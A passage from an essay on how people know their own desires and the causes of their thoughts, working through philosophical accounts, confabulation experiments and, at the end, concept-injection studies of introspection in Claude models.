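In *A puzzle about desire*, Jared Peterson objects to this last step. His example is someone who goes out to meet Sam instead of staying in with a book. She may see nothing better about meeting Sam and still know that she wants to read, although on Byrne's account her intention to go out should have stopped her from concluding that. If a defender replies that she must see something better in meeting Sam because she left the house, then the man on the sofa must also see something better in staying there, and Byrne can no longer explain why he doesn't think he wants to cycle.

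### The drink and the photographs

Ashwell objects more generally that what people judge valuable can differ from what they know they want. For example, she can judge that exercise is valuable while knowing that she doesn't want to do any, and she can know that she wants another drink while judging that it's a bad idea.

According to Ashwell, Byrne denies that people ever desire things they don't value. In his sense, to value something is only to think that there is something to be said for it, as there is for a cup of tea or for singing in the shower. Even a drinker who has had enough can see that another glass would taste good. Ashwell replies that this weak sense of valuing makes the exercise problem worse, because people then value even more things that they don't want. Burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, so there is something to be said for it, but she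 knows that she has no desire to do it.

Byrne can partly answer this, because *Knowing What I Want* requires an option to be desirable overall, not just in some respect. That rules out burning the photographs, but it makes the drink a problem again, unless the drinker can think it desirable overall and still a bad idea. Perhaps he can, since Byrne means "desirable" in a sense close to "pleasant". This seems to me the best defence of the rule, but it shifts the rule from what the drinker judges worth doing towards how the drink appeals to him.

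Ashwell makes that move openly in an alternative she considers on behalf of the transparency method. She believes her doctor and the newspapers when they say exercise is valuable, but it doesn't look attractive to her. The drink does, though she has reasons to distrust that appearance. People might therefore know their desires from how things appear to them, with a chocolate cake looking tasty in much the way it looks brown.

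This would help Mara with the radio talk. If the broadcaster said that people who forgive are happier, and she believed him, she may now judge that forgiving Tom is desirable. By Byrne's rule, she would conclude that she wants to forgive Tom. But she got that judgment from someone else, just as Ashwell got her belief that flossing is desirable from her dentist. Beliefs that come from testimony only sometimes bring a desire with them. Mara should ask whether the prospect of forgiving Tom appeals to her when she thinks about him, rather than whether forgiveness is generally beneficial.

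Webber reaches a similar view through Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people usually experience their desires in how the world looks to them. A glass of water looks inviting to someone who is thirsty, and an alarm clock sounds like a demand to someone who wants to be at work on time. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel decides to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental, but at the water's edge he finds that he can't. Webber thinks Daniel relied on the evidence an observer would have, and misread it, when he should have attended to how the cats appealed to him. Mara could make the same mistake if she reasoned that she can't want to forgive Tom because she isn't that sort of person.

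Ashwell doesn't think that the appeal to appearances entirely succeeds. People can like something without feeling any motivation to get it, or feel motivated to get something they don't like, and how attractive a thing looks seems to match liking better than wanting. To find out whether they feel a pull towards it, they have to attend to the pull. Ashwell also cites research on how young children talk, which shows that they recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things, earlier than they contrast their own beliefs with other people's. If people inferred their desires from a desirability that seemed to belong to the object, children should often assume instead that everyone wants what they want. She concludes that people who want to know their desires have to "keep one eye on" themselves. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, makes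 a similar complaint about the accounts of Moran, Byrne and Ashwell, arguing that they either fail to explain why people have authority about their desires or fail to show people learning their desires by looking outward.

### Ordering from a menu

In *Knowing what you Want*, Eric Marcus asks how a hungry person can find out what he wants by reading a menu, which lists dishes and contains nothing about him. Marcus thinks this isn't a good case for transparency, although it looks like one. As the diner reads, he imagines eating the dishes, and one of them pleases him in anticipation. On Marcus's view, that pleasure is the desire, or at least the kind of desire that aims at enjoyment. The diner therefore doesn't have to infer that he wants the dish, any more than someone enjoying ice cream has to infer that it is the ice cream he is enjoying.

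Marcus therefore rejects Byrne's rule for this kind of desire. When the diner thinks that the curry would taste good, he means that it would taste good to him, so he isn't really looking outward. Marcus also thinks that no inference could give him the right kind of knowledge. His character Issa is hungry and doesn't know what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her it must be ice cream, because whenever she asks this question and eats anything else, she regrets it. Rudy may well be right, but if Issa then goes to the freezer, Marcus describes her as acting on Rudy's advice, not on her desire. He says she is inside the desire only in a different case, when she wakes in the night dying for a bowl of ice cream and marches to the freezer.

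If Marcus is right, Mara should imagine in some detail forgiving Tom, perhaps telling him or meeting him in the street without going stiff, and see whether it pleases her. He warns that the pleasure can mislead. A person can look forward to an affair with a film star, find it miserable, and say afterwards that he only thought he wanted it. That person is right in the sense of "want" that Marcus takes to be central, because what someone really wants has to please him when he gets it. So Mara could not be certain that she wanted to forgive Tom until she had done it, and perhaps not for some time after that.

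Mara may also want to forgive Tom for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. Marcus, for example, splits the bacon equally between his children because that is fair, and he knows he wants an even split because he knows what he considers fair. If Mara's desire were like his, she could find it by asking herself what she thinks is right.

### Working back to a cause

Lawlor's main example is a young mother called Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she doesn't know whether they are an answer to something she has been thinking about for months or a sign that it's time to consider it properly. Lawlor thinks Katherine faces a question about what she wants, which is different from the question of what she should do.

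Katherine then notices that, as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. Lawlor calls such experiences internal promptings, which include bodily sensations, images and sentences heard in the mind.

Katherine then tries out an explanation, "I think I want another." She may feel settled, or she may find herself thinking "No, that's not it" and going back over the same scenes. In that case, she starts to replay them on purpose and ask why she keeps returning to them. She might notice that the child she imagines is always just like the one she has. That suggests a different desire, perhaps to have her son all over again.

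Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine has identified a desire, neither conclusive. The desire explains why these particular thoughts have been coming to her, and once she has named it, the thoughts change. The voice and the pangs of envy stop, and she begins to feel anticipation and to ask how they might manage with two children. Being able to live with an answer is a weaker sign. Some people are so uncomfortable not knowing that they settle on the first answer and try to live by it. Others keep thinking of alternative desires and never settle.

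Throughout, Katherine is asking "What makes me keep thinking of this?", not which thoughts would be reasonable for a woman in her position. Her conclusion that she wants a child also depends on several other conclusions. If she decides that the pang was irritation rather than envy, she has less reason to think she wants a child.

In *How do we know our own desires?*, Katja Grace (2016) describes longing for something without knowing what. She imagines drinking water to see whether it appeals, then imagines other candidates, such as sex and company. She suggests that noticing a desire and noticing what it is for may be separate acts, and that if people mostly infer their desires this way, they are probably wrong fairly often.

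Lawlor also suggests why an unbidden sentence can seem like a message from oneself. A vivid image or phrase attracts attention, and a person is more likely to act on a desire that she attends to. Desires that tend to produce such images would therefore be satisfied more often, even if no one composed the images to inform her of anything. Lawlor calls this speculative. If it's right, the impression of a message is an illusion, but the phrase can still be a symptom of the desire.

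### Testing Mara's thought

The inference is only as reliable as the link between promptings and desires, and the earlier findings on mind-pops cast doubt on that link. Lawlor describes someone who hears the words "Point Reyes" in her inner ear and takes them to come from a wish to see that part of California again. Kvavilashvili's "Acapulco" came from the television news, and nobody would infer from it that she wanted to go there. Peterson makes the general point that if promptings occur with some regularity without a desire causing them, an inference from them may not be very reliable.

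So the sentence "I want to forgive him", on the day of the radio talk, is weak evidence that Mara wants to. Promptings that the talk doesn't explain are better evidence. If she was picturing a reconciliation last month, or has for some time felt a pang when she passes the old shop, the talk can't have caused that.

She would also have to consider which desire it is, as Katherine did. There are at least four candidates, and she can try to tell them apart by imagining situations in which they would make her react differently. For example, she could picture waking up tomorrow with her anger gone but without having changed her mind about anything, and then picture forgiving Tom but never working with him again.

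| What may lie behind the thought | Her anger simply vanishes | She forgives Tom but they never work together |
|---|---|---|
| A desire to forgive Tom | Something still seems unfinished | Appealing |
| A desire to stop feeling angry | Relief, and the matter seems closed | Appealing only because the anger would go |
| A desire to have the old business back | Slightly helpful | Disappointing |
| A phrase from the radio, with no desire behind it | Mild relief at most | Little reaction |

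The reactions in the table are guesses, and Mara's own may be faint or mixed. She may have more than one of these desires. She may also imagine the reaction she expects, and since she thinks of herself as unforgiving, she might expect to find that she only wants the anger to stop. But the exercise at least gives her hypotheses that could turn out to be wrong, which she doesn't get by repeating the sentence to herself and asking whether it feels true.

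Lawlor argues that defenders of outward-looking methods also end up relying on something like this. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a rational person who wants something will say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and that being rational and understanding the concept of desire are enough for her to know that she wants it. Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" It's hard to believe Katherine would simply know the answer. She would have to see what thoughts and feelings the offer stirred up, and interpret them.

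### Knowing oneself as a spectator

Moran would accept that Mara might learn something by these means, but he worries that she would learn it as a spectator. In one of his examples, which Lawlor discusses, a woman accepts on someone else's word that she feels betrayed. If she can neither endorse the feeling nor withhold her endorsement, and if doing so would make no difference to what she feels, then the information might as well be about another person. Moran thinks the same is true of anything people learn about their own attitudes purely from evidence, however private and reliable that evidence is.

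Lawlor replies that this view confuses knowing what one wants with knowing what to want. Mara can sensibly set aside whether forgiving Tom would be wise and ask whether she wants to. She might find that she does, but decide against it. She might also find that she has spent months working towards forgiving him because her family expects it, and that she doesn't want to. These discoveries would be hard to make sense of if endorsing a desire were part of knowing about it.

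I think Lawlor is right on the narrower point. Someone who learns that she has a desire she disapproves of has learned something true about herself. But Moran's worry remains, because it matters what Mara can do with the knowledge. Marcus develops the worry on these grounds, though he grants that causal self-interpretation can help a confused person. He compares it to a ladder she can discard once it has led her back inside her desire. Until then she is in Issa's position with Rudy. Mara could sign a letter of forgiveness because she had inferred that part of her wanted to, but it isn't clear that she would be forgiving Tom, at least on Hieronymi's view that forgiving involves a change in how she sees the matter.

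There is a separate dispute over whether this kind of inference gives anyone privileged access. Peterson (2017), in a dissertation also called *A Puzzle about Desire*, takes this to require both security and a method of one's own, and points out that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- All desires are dispositions, for example to act in certain ways.
- People have privileged access to some of their desires.
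- Nobody has privileged access to a disposition.

The last claim rests on an argument by Brie Gertler. To know that they have a disposition, people must know what they would do or feel in situations they may never have faced, and they can't learn about some of the factors that would affect this through introspection.

One reply is that the evidence is private even if the reasoning is ordinary. Mara's sister can't hear the sentence in Mara's head or feel her pang outside the shop. Peterson reports that Quassim Cassam, like Lawlor, thinks people know many of their desires from such promptings, and that Cassam means lasting desires, not passing urges. But Peterson asks for both a first-personal method and secure results, and private evidence provides only the first. He doubts that Cassam himself would call this privileged access.

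Peter Carruthers is more sceptical. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, using the same mental faculty they use to interpret other people. This faculty relies on sensory evidence, which includes inner speech and images when people interpret themselves. On this view Mara has more evidence than her sister but no better way of using it. If the sister has known her for forty years and has no stake in the answer, she might use the evidence better.

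Peterson's stranded driver, who runs out of water while walking through the Nevada desert in a heat wave, is an obvious difficulty for such a view. He doesn't seem to be working out that he wants a drink, and it would be odd to ask him for his evidence. Lawlor accepts that thirst can seem like this, and that people may know some simple desires directly. She adds that an inference can be too quick to notice. A person asked how she knows she wants to go for a run might say "I just do", but she may have inferred it from a restlessness in her legs and an image of the path. Peterson gives up the claim that all desires are dispositions. He thinks some consist in a felt attraction, and that a person can know about these because she feels them. That is plausible for the driver, but less so for a desire that Mara may have had for ten years and seldom felt.

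### Which method suits which desire

A person hardly needs a method to recognise strong, simple desires such as thirst. To choose among pleasures, she does best to imagine each one and see what appeals, as when choosing from a menu. The transparency method in its original form works best when the desire depends on reasons. Someone who wants to change jobs because the pay is bad will usually discover that desire by thinking about the pay, and she can expect the desire to weaken if her employer doubles her pay. Causal self-interpretation is most useful when a desire is complicated or easily mistaken for a similar one, or when the person's reasons and reactions conflict. It is also the method most prone to error about causes, and psychologists have often found that people give the wrong causes for their own reactions.

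An unbidden desire that the person doesn't endorse is the hard case for transparency. Suppose Mara considers forgiving Tom and sees nothing in its favour. He lied to her for a year, he apologised only when he needed a partner, and she thinks he should live with it. On Moran's account, she has made up her mind, and there is no desire to forgive him that she can know in the ordinary way. Byrne has a companion rule: if doing something is undesirable, believe that you do not want to do it. By this rule, she would conclude that she doesn't want to forgive Tom. If she does want to, she would be wrong, and further thought about Tom's conduct would not correct her.

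If she looks for something attractive in forgiving him only because she has noticed an inclination to do it, she already has evidence that she wants to forgive him, and she got it by attending to herself. This holds even if, as a defender could say, perhaps rightly, she must find something attractive in forgiving him to have the inclination at all. Asking how the prospect strikes her, as Ashwell and Webber suggest, is better than asking what she thinks of it, but an unwelcome desire may appear only now and then, and not when she checks.

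When Mara considers whether forgiving Tom is desirable and concludes that it isn't, she finds out what she thinks of forgiving him. Her conclusion is some evidence about what she wants, because people tend to want what they think desirable. If she still keeps drafting friendly messages to him, the messages are better evidence, although she would have to work out whether she cares about Tom or the business.

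## Mistakes about where a motive came from

Lawlor's method works only if people can tell what causes their inner promptings. For about fifty years, psychologists have tested how well people can identify the causes of their own thoughts and choices. They have found many wrong answers, often from people who showed no sign of guessing.

### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in shops where the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, almost everybody said no. The researchers found the effect of position by accident, after trying without success to manipulate the smell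 of the garments.

Another of their experiments is closer to Mara's situation. Eighty-one male students memorised pairs of words and then did word association tasks, such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean" and "moon" to make students more likely to think of Tide. On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked students why they had thought of Tide, typical answers were that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still remember nearly all the pairs.

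Some of these answers may have been correct. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without learning the pairs, then about half of those who said it after learning them would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" could be the whole explanation. But a student had no obvious way to tell which half he was in. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. These reports did not match the real influence well. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

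People can also credit the wrong cause when the right one is in front of them. Nisbett and Wilson retell a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and within 45 seconds the person typically tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not.

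### A plausible cause in place of a remembered one

Sackur recounts Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people make these mistakes because they go by which causes seem plausible. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be relying on the fact that people generally enjoy parties for that reason. He might check that his worst enemies weren't there, but he need not have observed what made him enjoy himself.

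This judgment can easily feel like a memory of what happened, because people do know a lot about their own minds, including what they were paying attention to, what they felt and what they were planning. A psychology professor who solved Maier's problem said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have, and the picture may even have helped, but he was describing something that came to mind along the way, not how he reached the solution. It would be natural for him to think he had described both.

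Psychologists call a person's explanation of where their motive came from confabulation when it is false but sincerely believed. Most of these explanations are sensible, although the word can suggest a wild story. They are often true of other people, or of the same person on another day.

If people rely on plausibility, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should do about as well as they do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. People who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence them. The table gives the correlations,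 where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| What the women judged | Their reports compared with outsiders' guesses | Their reports compared with the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials should count, but so were the outsiders, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three qualities, the women's answers closely matched the outsiders' answers but hardly matched the facts.

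The correlations look more precise than they are. Each compares group averages for only five details, so one unusual detail could change it greatly, and averages can hide individuals who knew exactly what had moved them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their own reasons. The study is still a useful warning for Mara. If anybody who heard her story would explain the thought the same way she does, then how easily the explanation comes to her is little evidence that she observed the cause.

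### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking survey, the effect of position shows up only in the totals, so nobody can prove that a particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

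The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Including the switches they claimed to have noticed only when questioned afterwards, the total was at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". When asked whether they would spot such a switch in a hypothetical experiment, 84% of those who had noticed nothing thought they would.

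People gave reasons for these choices as readily as for their real ones. Independent raters found no difference between the two sets of explanations in confidence, detail or emotion. Some explanations could not have been correct because they cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. But a few people mentioned something true only of the face they had originally chosen. One participant, holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn, claimed to have liked her smile. Many other explanations were too general to match to either face. So the experiment shows that some explanations were confabulated and that at least a few reported a real reason.

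The effect extends beyond photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly swapped the contents of the containers, and asked them to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

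People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect movement. They rejected it with high confidence, and doing so changed their later preferences. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by how their hands had moved.

People had little reason to care about these choices. Mara would notice if a lawyer handed her a contract to work with someone other than Tom. But a person who hears herself give a reason for a choice may come to believe the reason, and that could also happen when the choice is more serious. If a friend says Mara has obviously decided to forgive Tom and asks her why, she should be wary of how easily she can answer.

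### Fear and attraction on a bridge

*Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety* (Dutton and Aron, 1974) is often used in textbooks to illustrate errors about the source of a feeling. A woman approached men crossing either a narrow suspension bridge, 230 feet above a canyon in British Columbia, or a solid bridge ten feet above a stream. She asked them to write a short story about a picture, and offered her telephone number in case they wanted to hear more about the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sexual content of the stories averaged 2.47 on the high bridge and 1.41 on the low one. Of the men who took the number, 9 of 18 from the high bridge called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. There was no such difference when the interviewer was a man.

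The popular explanation is that the men felt their hearts pounding and mistook fear for attraction, though the researchers never asked them what had caused their feelings. The researchers acknowledged that a different sort of man might visit the high bridge, so they ran a second study with only visitors to that bridge, comparing men on it with men who had crossed at least ten minutes earlier. The sexual content of the stories again differed, scoring 2.99 for the men on the bridge and 1.92 for the others. In a third study, in a laboratory, 80 male students expected either a strong or a weak electric shock. Those who expected a strong one were more attracted to a woman who appeared to be a fellow participant.

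Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright?*, rechecked the figures and found problems. Nobody had assigned the men to the two bridges at random. For the second study, Dutton and Aron reported that 13 of 20 men on the bridge called, compared with 7 of 23 in the other group, but only 19 men in that group had taken the phone number. With the correct total, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real effect, above the usual limit of 5%. The calls also came some time later, when the men were presumably no longer frightened. In the original paper, the average scores for stories written for the male interviewer are 0.80 and 0.61, which are below the lowest score the scale allows.

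Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Kenrick, Cialdini and Linder (1979) expected frightened men to correctly attribute their fear to the experiment, and failed four times to reproduce the increase in attraction. Allen, Kenrick and colleagues (1989), in *Arousal and Attraction*, did find an increase using Dutton and Aron's method of inducing fear. They argued that people don't have to mistake the source of their arousal for this to happen, because arousal may strengthen whatever response they were already inclined to make. Foster et al. (1998) support them on one point in a meta-analysis also titled *Arousal and Attraction*, which found that arousal affects attraction even when its source is fairly obvious.

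So fear can probably increase attraction, but the bridge experiment is poor evidence that people confuse the two. If Mara is nervous about putting her savings into a business again, that might intensify her existing warmth towards Tom. She would then be right that she feels warmly towards him, and she could also know that she was nervous.

### Where a memory seems to come from

Mara might also forget that an idea came from the radio and take it for her own. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, explain how this can happen. On their account, when people recall something, they work out where it came from using the qualities of the memory, often quickly and without noticing. They do not usually store a memory with a label that gives its source.

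Memories of things people saw or heard tend to include more sights and sounds, and more detail about the time and place. Memories of things they thought or imagined tend to include more traces of mental work, such as searching for a word or putting an argument together. A person who remembers a sentence in a stranger's voice, along with the smell of toast, will probably conclude that she heard it on a programme at breakfast. If she remembers only the sentence, it may seem to be her own. She can also reason more slowly, by asking whether she could have known such a thing before the programme, or whether it sounds like something she would say.

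As in Nisbett and Wilson's proposal about reasons, a person infers a cause from indirect signs but experiences the inference as remembering. The signs are better here, though. The sound of a voice is evidence that someone spoke, and people usually get the sources of their memories right. They do worse when the two kinds of memory resemble each other. If Mara repeated the broadcaster's phrase to herself while she washed up and applied it to Tom, her memory of it will include traces of that mental work. By evening, she may honestly remember having thought of it herself.

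The theory is about how people infer the origins of their memories, knowledge and beliefs. It does not show that they infer the origins of their desires in the same way, and a desire may have no definite beginning to remember. The theory applies better to the sentence "I want to forgive him" than to any desire behind it.

### Whether the experiments measured ignorance

Some psychologists think the experiments underestimate what people know. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that a test of awareness has to cover whatever actually influenced the decision, take place before people forget, and be sensitive enough to detect knowledge they hold with little confidence. They think much of the famous evidence comes from tests that fail at least one of these conditions.

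Suppose a shopper in the stocking survey looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. The stockings are identical, so she will tend to choose the rightmost pair, but only because she looked at it last. If the interviewer asks whether the pair's position influenced her, she can reasonably say no, since she would have chosen a different pair if she had started from the other end. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people may have held off from choosing the first things they saw, as shoppers do. They also accepted that some people might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the survey misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

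In the experiment with faces, Johansson and colleagues relied mainly on people to report the switched photographs without being asked. They accept that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had made people say, after each choice, whether the photograph was the right one. They have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches at once if that had been the task. But they reply that people are not asked such questions in ordinary life, so their method shows how people behave when they have no reason to be suspicious.

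Both sides have a point. The experiments are good evidence about the explanation Mara would give if somebody asked her over coffee why she was thinking about forgiveness. They are weaker evidence about what she could find out if she suspected the radio had prompted the thought and spent an evening on the question. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if they were coached, or interrupted partway through the process.

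The researchers also chose experiments in which they hoped people would make mistakes, which would normally be a reason to distrust a high rate of error. That reason is weaker than it seems here, because they report that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

### One action with several motives

Hubacher Haerle's philosophical reply, *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, accepts the results but argues that sceptics rely on a "myth of the one true motive". When they find a cause that a person did not mention, they conclude that the motive she did mention had nothing to do with her action, which would follow only if an action had a single cause.

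He describes two other possibilities. The hidden cause and the motive may both contribute, so that a shopper picks a pair of stockings partly because it is on the right and partly because she likes how it looks. Or the hidden cause may work through the motive. Being on the right might make the stockings look nicer, and she chooses them because they look nicer. In either case, "I chose them because they looked the nicest" is true but incomplete. Every explanation is incomplete, and we do not usually say that a person is ignorant of her motive just because she can't give its full history.

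He applies this to an example from Timothy Wilson. A woman orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger and explains that it is a little healthier. Earlier that day she passed someone very overweight, which made her think about her own weight, though she doesn't realise it. Hubacher Haerle sees nothing wrong with her explanation, because the encounter led her to care about her health at lunch, and that concern led her to order the sandwich.

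The argument shows that many of the participants could have been right about their motives. They still may not have known them, since knowledge requires more than a lucky guess, as Hubacher Haerle agrees. If the shopper said that the stockings looked nicest only because that is what people say about stockings, she would not know her motive even if she happened to be right. He thinks the experiments don't prove that people are guessing in this way. But the job applicant study gives some reason to suspect it, since people who had never seen the file gave nearly the same answers.

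The reply also sets a low standard, as he recognises, because a motive would count even if it contributed very little. In the stocking survey, position predicted people's choices much better than their reasons did. By this standard, someone who gives a thousand pounds to a hospital, mostly to impress a neighbour and very slightly out of kindness, would be telling the truth if she said she gave out of kindness, though most people would still think she had missed her main motive.

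Choice blindness is harder for him to explain. A liking for dark hair can't have contributed to a person's choice of a blonde, however many causes the choice had. He replies that people rarely face experimenters who secretly swap things, so we may learn little about ordinary self-knowledge from the result. This is partly fair, but the swap only exposes the confabulation and doesn't explain why people produced it so easily.

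### Being wrong about the feeling and being wrong about its cause

People may be right about what they feel or want and wrong about why. The student who said "Tide" knew which word had come to him, and the shopper presumably knew which stockings she preferred. Any mistake they made was about the cause. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

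A few of the studies do suggest errors about the attitude itself. The people holding the wrong photograph were mistaken about which face they had preferred a moment earlier. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children for racial integration. A week or two later, groups of students who agreed with each other discussed the subject with another student, whom the researchers had secretly prepared to argue the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. These students, on average, remembered having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had warned that they would check the students' recall of their original opinion. The students apparently knew their current opinion, but nobody reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

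If Mara were like these students, the radio talk could make her want to forgive Tom, and she could then believe she had wanted to for years. She would be wrong only about when the desire began. Her memory of past feelings is therefore weaker evidence than a message or diary entry she wrote at the time.

A mistake about what caused a desire undermines some ways of knowing the desire more than others. Peterson's stranded driver can know that he wants water without any view about what caused his thirst. Mara can likewise know that she wants to make peace with Tom if the prospect plainly appeals to her, even if she is wrong about why it appeals. But if she relies on Lawlor's method and gets the cause of her promptings wrong, she gets the desire wrong as well.

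### The radio talk and a change of heart

Mara has two obvious explanations for why she thought of forgiveness. She may be softening towards Tom, or the radio talk she had just heard about forgiveness may have prompted the thought. Both fit what she has noticed so far, since either might well lead someone to think of forgiveness while considering Tom's offer. Each is plausible enough that, once it occurs to her, she may feel she is remembering what happened.

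The explanations are also compatible, in the two ways that Hubacher Haerle describes. The talk and the softening may have worked together, perhaps because Mara has been less angry since the spring and the talk gave her the word for it. Or the talk may have caused the softening. If the broadcaster described a betrayal like hers, and that changed how she saw Tom, then she thought of forgiveness because of both the talk and the softening.

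The talk alone may also have made Mara think of forgiveness, but she can't conclude that just from having heard the word that morning. She would also need some idea of how likely the thought already was. In the experiment with word pairs, the pairs doubled, on average, the chance that people would think of the target words. If the radio talk had the same effect, then in about half of such cases the thought would have come that day anyway. The true figure for a radio talk could be much higher or lower.

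She may favour one explanation for reasons unrelated to its truth. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people expect large effects to have large causes, and a ten-minute radio item can seem too trivial to explain a change in how she feels about a man who deceived her. That would push her towards explaining the change by a gradual loss of anger. But she might favour the radio talk because it is a single event that she can easily remember and point to, unlike a gradual change.

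To tell the two explanations apart, she needs evidence that one predicts better than the other. Any sign of warmth towards Tom from before the talk would suggest that she had already softened towards him. If other phrases from the programme have been coming to her all day, including some unrelated to Tom, that would suggest the word came from the talk. If she finds both, then probably the desire was there before the talk, and the talk helped bring the word to mind.

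## Experiments that plant a concept in a language model

Mara can look for signs that the radio talk brought the word "forgiveness" to mind, but nobody can check those signs against a record of what went on in her head. Psychologists usually have the same problem with the people they study. But an experimenter can plant a concept in a language model on some trials and not on others, then compare the model's answers with what was planted.

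### How to plant a concept

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces an answer by repeating this calculation, adding one piece each time. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Many concepts correspond to recognisable patterns in these activations. In concept injection, an experimenter adds the pattern for a concept to the activations in one layer, without changing the text the model is processing.

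In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this technique on nine versions of Claude, which his employer, Anthropic, develops. He first published the results in October 2025. To find the pattern for bread, for example, he recorded the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The injection changes a layer's activations *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the pattern and *α* is the strength of the injection.

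Researchers often call the planted pattern a "thought" and say that a model "notices" it, as shorthand for what the activations contain and what the model writes. Lindsey does not try to settle whether models have experiences.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions.

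- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* The description depends on the state, so that if the state had been different, the description would have been too. A model that describes itself as a "transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating something from its training.
- *Internality.* The state influences the description from inside the model, and not through text that the model has already produced. If a model writes three sentences about the sea and then says that the sea is on its mind, any reader could have worked that out.
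- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before, or while, it describes the state.

A shopper who gives her true motive for choosing a pair of stockings, but only because people generally give that kind of reason, would meet the accuracy condition but not the grounding condition.

Lindsey explains the need for the last condition with an example. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while an injection pushes it to produce the word "love". The model might naturally begin with "I am thinking about", and the injection would then make the next word "love". The answer is true, and it depends on the model's state by an internal route. But the model could give this answer without having registered that it was thinking about love until the word came out.

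He could not test this condition directly, so he asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. A push towards a word such as "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes" to that question. To answer correctly, the model must also use the fact that the pattern is present.

### How often Claude noticed

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject thoughts into its "mind" and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said yes and named the right concept. The model also had to report the detection before or while first naming the concept, because once it had written a word such as "bread", it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

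Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it produced no false reports of one. The true rate of false reports could still be as high as 3%, but that would be far below 20%.

Lindsey tried many layers and four strengths, with 50 trials for each combination. The 20% figure comes from the most successful combination, which used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Because it is the best result from many small samples, it probably overstates the true rate a little. However, Opus 4.1 also detected injections on 18% of 50 trials with a different prompt.

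That prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Lindsey included it because an injection might simply push the model to mention bread, and claiming to have detected a thought about bread would be an easy way to do so. With the new prompt, the model could mention bread whether it answered yes or no, so this pressure no longer favoured a yes. He also checked whether injections made the model say yes to everything. The same injections did not produce more yes answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

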